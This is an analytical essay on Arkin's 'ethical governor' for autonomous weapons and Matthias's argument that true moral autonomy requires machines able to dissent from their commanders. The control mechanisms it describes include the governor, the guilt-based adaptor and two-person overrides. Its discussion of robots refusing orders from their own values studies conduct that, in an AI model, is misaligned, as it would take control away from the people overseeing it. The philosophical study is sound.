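In the DARPA-funded *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin and colleagues separate law from ethics much more clearly than the governor did. The paper is undated, but it cites a meeting held in May 2024, and its contract number points to the 2025 fiscal year. Two of its four authors work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Arkin and colleagues now write that the laws of war do not cover every ethical concern, and they propose a score with a separate part for each. A weapon gets a number for legality and optional letters for ethical abilities beyond the law:

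| Part of the score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | Minimal legal compliance, as a military lawyer defines it |
| Higher numbers | Increasing percentage improvements over that minimum |
| A | Double intention: deliberately reducing harm to civilians |
| B | Honour |
| C | Assurance about the justice of going to war |
| D | Help with difficult choices, such as those involving child soldiers |

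The weapon gets such a score for each of five principles that the US Department of Defense has adopted for responsible AI. It might earn 2A for responsibility. The scores depend on the mission's ethical difficulty, the weapon's design and test records, and its behavior in simulation. Arkin and colleagues don't give a score for the convoy case.

This partly answers Matthias's charge. A commander who saw a 1 with no letters would know that the weapon had met the legal minimum and shown nothing more. Unlike the governor, the scheme also has a place for the child soldier.

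But the letters can only add to a score. An ethical failing can't lower the number, so a weapon that would lawfully shoot the child could lack the letter D and still pass. The governor applied double intention to every attack, but this scheme makes it optional. The numbers are also a problem, because an attack is normally either lawful or not. Perhaps a higher number means that the weapon stays further within the legal limits, but Arkin and colleagues don't explain how they would measure a percentage improvement.

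Arkin and colleagues still mix laws, orders and moral rules in places. They describe the laws of war as encoded in "protocols such as the Geneva Conventions and Rules of Engagement", which puts treaties between states beside one side's orders. They also use "military operational values" to mean a combination of international law, normative ethics and the commander's intent. A commander's intent can change from day to day and is meant to favour the commander's own side.

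The letter C would be the hardest to award honestly. The scores are meant for commanders, operators and testing organisations, so a military might have to judge whether its own government's war was just.

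## Conscience, dissent and the comparison with human soldiers

A military is unlikely to judge its own government's war unjust, but a single soldier can think it unjust and refuse to fight. Matthias considers such refusals central to morality, and he thinks Arkin's design does not allow for them. In the abstract of *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, he blames the idea of a governor, which suggests that ethical control means using negative feedback to correct deviations from a "reference ethical action". He argues that this view overlooks conscience and dissent.

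### Whether the governor is a feedback loop

Negative feedback is control that measures how far a system has strayed from a set value and pushes it back. In its simplest form, a controller computes the error

e = r − y

where r is the set value and y the measured one, and applies a correction in proportion to e. In Watt's governor, r is the chosen speed of the engine and y its actual speed.

The ethical governor mostly works as a gate, because it checks an attack before it happens. Even when it searches for a release position, it only compares predictions with one another and never measures what the bomb did.

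A separate component, the "ethical adaptor", is closer to what Matthias describes. Arkin's summary of the project, quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*, lists the suppression of unethical behaviour separately from "affective functions" that adapt the robot after an unethical action. In a prototype that Arkin built with Patrick Ulam, the software compares the damage from an attack with the governor's prediction. If the attack did more harm than predicted, the software increases a number labelled "guilt". As guilt passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of some weapons and eventually all of them. This is feedback, but only in one direction, because guilt cannot fall during a mission. The target value is the governor's own prediction, so an attack that kills ten bystanders exactly as predicted adds no guilt.

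Matthias's objection therefore describes the adaptor's machinery better than the governor's. But part of it applies to both, because in each case somebody fixes the standard in advance and the robot cannot question it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug thalidomide despite repeated pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. The pressure on Kelsey was a kind of feedback, and it pushed towards the wrong result. One could reply that Kelsey's conscience was also a feedback loop, with a standard of its own. If so, feedback can describe some moral behaviour, and what matters is where the standard comes from, which in the governor's case is other people.

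### What a refusal can prove

Matthias (2020) gives a fuller account of dissent in *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non‑humans*. He asks whether a machine could have dignity in Immanuel Kant's sense, a worth above any price. Kant bases human dignity on moral autonomy, the capacity to act on moral principles one has given oneself.

Following another person's commands isn't autonomy, even if the commands are good. An onlooker who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether the agent chose it. A remote-controlled robot might act impeccably because it has no alternative, and so might a robot whose built-in algorithm rules out every other choice. Matthias therefore looks for dissent as evidence of autonomy, and defines it as a refusal, based on one's own reasoning and values, to do what others prescribe. An unconscious soldier or a broken robot isn't dissenting by failing to carry out orders.

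Matthias compares this to a car rolling straight down a hill. The car would go straight anyway, so its path doesn't show whether the steering works. The driver has to turn the wheel to find out. Similarly, he says, a reasoned refusal shows that an agent can direct its own actions. He adds that the ability to refuse is what counts, so a soldier who obeys every order may still be autonomous.

The comparison with the car is weaker than it looks, because we know who is turning the car's wheel. A hidden operator could make a robot refuse an order, and a soldier might refuse one officer out of fear of another. An onlooker can't see whether the values behind a refusal are the agent's own, although Matthias writes that dissent shows moral autonomy "unambiguously". Refusal is still better evidence of autonomy than obedience, since it shows that the agent doesn't simply do whatever this commander says.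 Nobody needs such indirect evidence about Arkin's governor, because people wrote its rules and can read them.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

Matthias accepts that a machine can, in one sense, disagree with a person. A self-driving car may calculate that it should brake when its driver would swerve, because its sensors detected something the driver missed. He says the two would agree if they had the same data and neither made a mistake, since the car's software contains the values of its designer or operator.

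Matthias imagines two soldiers looking at the same person across a battlefield. Both classify the person as an enemy combatant, judge the person's intentions the same way, and follow the same laws and rules of engagement. They may still disagree about what to do because they have different views about fairness, religion or whether their side should be fighting. Matthias would call a war robot morally autonomous only if it could disagree with its designer, operator or commander in this way and refuse a command as a result.

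Matthias's claim that an algorithm allows only disagreement about facts fails to distinguish the robot's designers from its operator. Suppose a commander knows that a group of enemy soldiers is attending a funeral and orders the robot to bomb them anyway. The governor's data match the commander's beliefs exactly, and it blocks the attack. More data would not end this disagreement, so it is about values. But the values are those of the people who wrote the rule on cemeteries, and Matthias is right that the governor cannot dissent from its designers.

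Systems that learn are a harder case. Matthias says that a network makes no genuine moral choice because the patterns it learned in training and its surroundings determine what it does. But he also says that we can disregard the physical causes of human decisions when we ask whether people are free, so determinism alone can't distinguish a trained network from a soldier with an upbringing. The distinction then depends on his requirement that a robot decide by values it has "itself formed and adopted". Language models now refuse some requests and give moral reasons for doing so. Their developers trained them to do this, but parents and armies also instil values, and there is no agreed test for when a value has become one's own.

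Matthias also requires the robot to be an individual, which rules out a fleet of bodies controlled by one remote computer. He doubts that mass-produced copies could have dignity, but this seems less convincing as a point about conscience. If a thousand identical robots each refused on principle to shoot prisoners, being copies would not make any of their refusals worse.

Arkin deliberately avoided building a robot that forms its own values. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan cite Matthias's earlier work on the responsibility gap and keep machine learning that nobody can inspect out of the ethical components. The adaptor may change the stored constraints only between missions, and the operator must receive an explanation of each change. A robot with values of its own might satisfy Matthias's test for dissent, but its makers would be less able to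 predict its actions, and the responsibility gap would grow. Matthias doesn't have to solve this problem because he wants people to make these decisions, but anyone trying to meet his objection by building a better robot would have to.

### Refusing orders and overriding refusals

Arkin and his co-authors ask whether an armed robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They answer with "an unequivocal yes", because members of the armed forces are bound to obey only lawful orders. The robot should also explain its refusal by showing its operator each constraint the attack would break, with the reasons and, on request, the relevant law.

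An operator could stop an attack alone, but Arkin and colleagues suggest that overriding the governor to permit a forbidden attack should require codes from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system would then send a record to military lawyers and international authorities. After such an override, the robot would count as an extension of the soldier, and those who ordered the override would take full responsibility. Arkin and colleagues think these overrides might be defensible in an imminent catastrophe, but they generally advise against them and say it may be wise to leave the function out.

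In their logic, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If G means that the governor permits the attack and O that an override is switched on, the robot may fire when

G ⊕ O

is true, which means that exactly one of the two is true. Taken literally, this rule is dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator uses the override to stop it. The target then surrenders, so the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, G is now false and O is true, and the robot may fire at someone who has surrendered. A working system would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's decision changed, or use separate controls for stopping and permitting an attack.

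A program called the responsibility advisor prepares the operator before the mission. It checks the operator's identity and training, then shows each obligation to use force, along with any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The operator has to tick a box for each one and type a name to accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues tested the program with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One of the two scenarios came from video footage in which a helicopter crew shot three insurgents planting a bomb and then received an order to kill the wounded survivor. The program displayed the relevant duties towards prisoners. The test showed that the program could find the right text, but not whether reading it would change what anyone did, and Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments on that question.

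Matthias wouldn't count the robot's refusals as dissent. A robot that blocks an unlawful order is obeying an earlier instruction from its designers, and a commander with the right codes can cancel the refusal. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, reports that Matthias's 2011 article makes both points. He writes there that the governor follows its program "with no possibility of dissent or of questioning the commands issued to it". He adds that "ethical advisor" would be a better name because the military can adjust or override it. Arkin and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe an override as firing "despite contrary ethical recommendations". A commander can punish or replace a human soldier who refuses to shoot, but can't use a code to override the refusal.

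Slocombe and Dennis (2021) suggest that a governor could conflict with autonomy in a different way. A governor need not cause a problem in a machine without sentience, but in one with real agency it would raise questions about free will. There is no reason to think Arkin's robot has a will for the governor to suppress.

### Whether protecting civilians takes a conscience

Arkin can grant that the governor isn't a moral agent and still defend it as a safety device, because a civilian whom the robot spares is equally safe whether it acted from principle or followed its programming. He could no longer call the robot ethical in Matthias's sense, but he could still claim that it might save lives.

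Moral autonomy can also endanger civilians. Matthias says that true autonomy includes the ability to choose to act immorally, so an autonomous robot might reject an order to hold its fire. The governor can only prevent attacks, which gives it an advantage over a conscience in keeping a decent army within the law.

The advantage disappears when the people in charge give the governor bad rules, which a soldier might refuse to follow. So how much protection we lose by replacing soldiers with robots depends on how often soldiers refuse orders to do wrong and how often they do wrong without being ordered to.

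### The survey of soldiers in Iraq

Arkin relies on a report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, dated November 2006, on the mental health and battlefield ethics of soldiers and marines in Iraq. Its findings include these:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
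| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information.

These figures come from what soldiers said about themselves. Some may have hidden what they did, so the true rate of mistreatment could be higher. But a soldier who expresses contempt for civilians in a questionnaire may never harm one. "Mistreatment" here also included needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, and a governor that checks only lethal attacks would prevent neither. The survey shows that human conduct left much room for improvement, but it can't show that a robot would do better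 because it didn't cover robots.

The survey does support one of Arkin's reasons for expecting robots to behave better than soldiers. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and a robot need not be angry. The answers about reporting comrades support another of his ideas, that robots working alongside soldiers could record violations, though unarmed robots could do this too.

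Arkin also cites evidence that soldiers are reluctant to kill. In one US Army study from the Second World War, only 15% of the 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how the study's author, S. L. A. Marshall, arrived at these figures. If the figures are even roughly right, they also count against replacing soldiers with robots. Arkin presents the reluctance as a difficulty in training soldiers, but it must have saved many lives, and a robot that fires whenever its rules oblige it to would not share it.

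### Shoplifters, the Third Reich and the Arab Spring

When Reisener and Lehr asked Matthias about the army's findings, he replied that some customers in every shop steal, but nobody concludes that only machines should do the shopping. He said we have to live with the fact that people sometimes act badly, because they also have good sides. This comparison is a weak objection to Arkin. A shop can recover from some theft, but killing a civilian is irreversible, and we often hand tasks to machines when human error kills people, as with automatic brakes on trains. Arkin also isn't proposing to do without people, since he imagines robots working in teams with soldiers.

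Matthias's other examples are stronger. Some Germans saved lives by refusing orders under the Third Reich, and some soldiers would not shoot at their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. He says that robots that obeyed every order would have made both situations far worse.

Refusals of this kind can be rare even when they are safe. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any man who didn't feel able to take part in shooting the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. Of about 500 men, only a dozen or so accepted at first. An ethical governor with an intact rule against killing civilians would have blocked every shooting, but the government that ordered the massacre would also have controlled the governor's rules.

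The Arab Spring suggests that human soldiers can protect a population even if most of them aren't good. A ruler who wants to crush an uprising needs thousands of people to cooperate, and the order fails if enough of them hesitate. A ruler with robots wouldn't need their cooperation. This is Matthias's best reason for keeping people in armies, though it applies more strongly to a dictatorship than to the US forces Arkin had in mind.

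Matthias concedes that a machine might act better than a human if many conditions were met, and this also limits what he can claim for dissent. None of those conditions, such as open code and independent builders, would give the machine moral autonomy. If it could still act morally better than a soldier, then good conduct in war doesn't strictly require a conscience. Dissent is then a safeguard for when the conditions aren't met, as Matthias believes is the case now.

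### Better than soldiers, and respect for the enemy

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) rejects the comparison with soldiers as a standard. He argues that someone who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse it by pointing out that others kill three. We may reasonably expect soldiers to obey the rule against such killings perfectly, even though they seldom do. Sending a machine that we expect to break the rule, but less often than soldiers do, is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

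This argument is persuasive about the person who pulls the trigger, but less so about the commander who chooses whether to send soldiers or robots. The commander knows that soldiers will also make mistakes and commit crimes. If the robot would kill two civilians where soldiers would kill three, the third civilian has a strong claim to be considered, and one can accept this without thinking that only numbers matter. Sparrow could reply that soldiers are themselves bound by the rule and can be held responsible for breaking it, which is a real difference but would not help the third civilian.

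Sparrow also doubts that a governor could do ethics at all, because ethics is "a realm of meanings". One has to understand intention, rights and justice to recognise murder, and its place among human moral and emotional responses to see why it is a great evil. Yet he thinks Arkin's case is stronger than many critics allow where a robot needs little of this understanding. Submarines, combat aircraft and air defences are fairly easy to tell from civilian objects, and few civilians may be nearby. In such settings a robot might even distinguish targets more reliably than people do. It would still have difficulty recognising when a crew has surrendered or can no longer fight.

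Sparrow's remaining objection concerns the enemy. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons, which requires some relationship between the killer and the killed. That relationship is missing if the robot decides whom to kill, but if the robot is only a tool, the relationship may exist between the target and the officer who launched the robot, as it does with a cruise missile. Sparrow then appeals to social convention. Most people, he says, feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, much as they feel that mutilating a corpse is disrespectful although the dead can't suffer. He admits that this is a weaker basis than critics might want, but thinks it can support a ban. But conventions change, and people might come to see robots as no more disrespectful than missiles.

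Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, is more concerned with how the word "ethical" affects our judgement of these machines. She argues that such language encourages people to hand over decisions for which they remain responsible, and she would call Arkin's system "a military situation advisor". The adaptor's "guilt" illustrates the problem, since a number that disables weapons has little in common with remorse. Sharkey grants that attempts to build ethical robots may teach us something about ethics, but she thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that call for moral understanding.

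Sharkey and Sparrow would object for different reasons to a robot submarine that hunts warships far from any civilians. Sharkey's worry about moral understanding would apply mainly when the submarine had to judge whether a crew was still fighting. Sparrow would object even if it judged every such case correctly, because someone would still have sent a machine to kill people.
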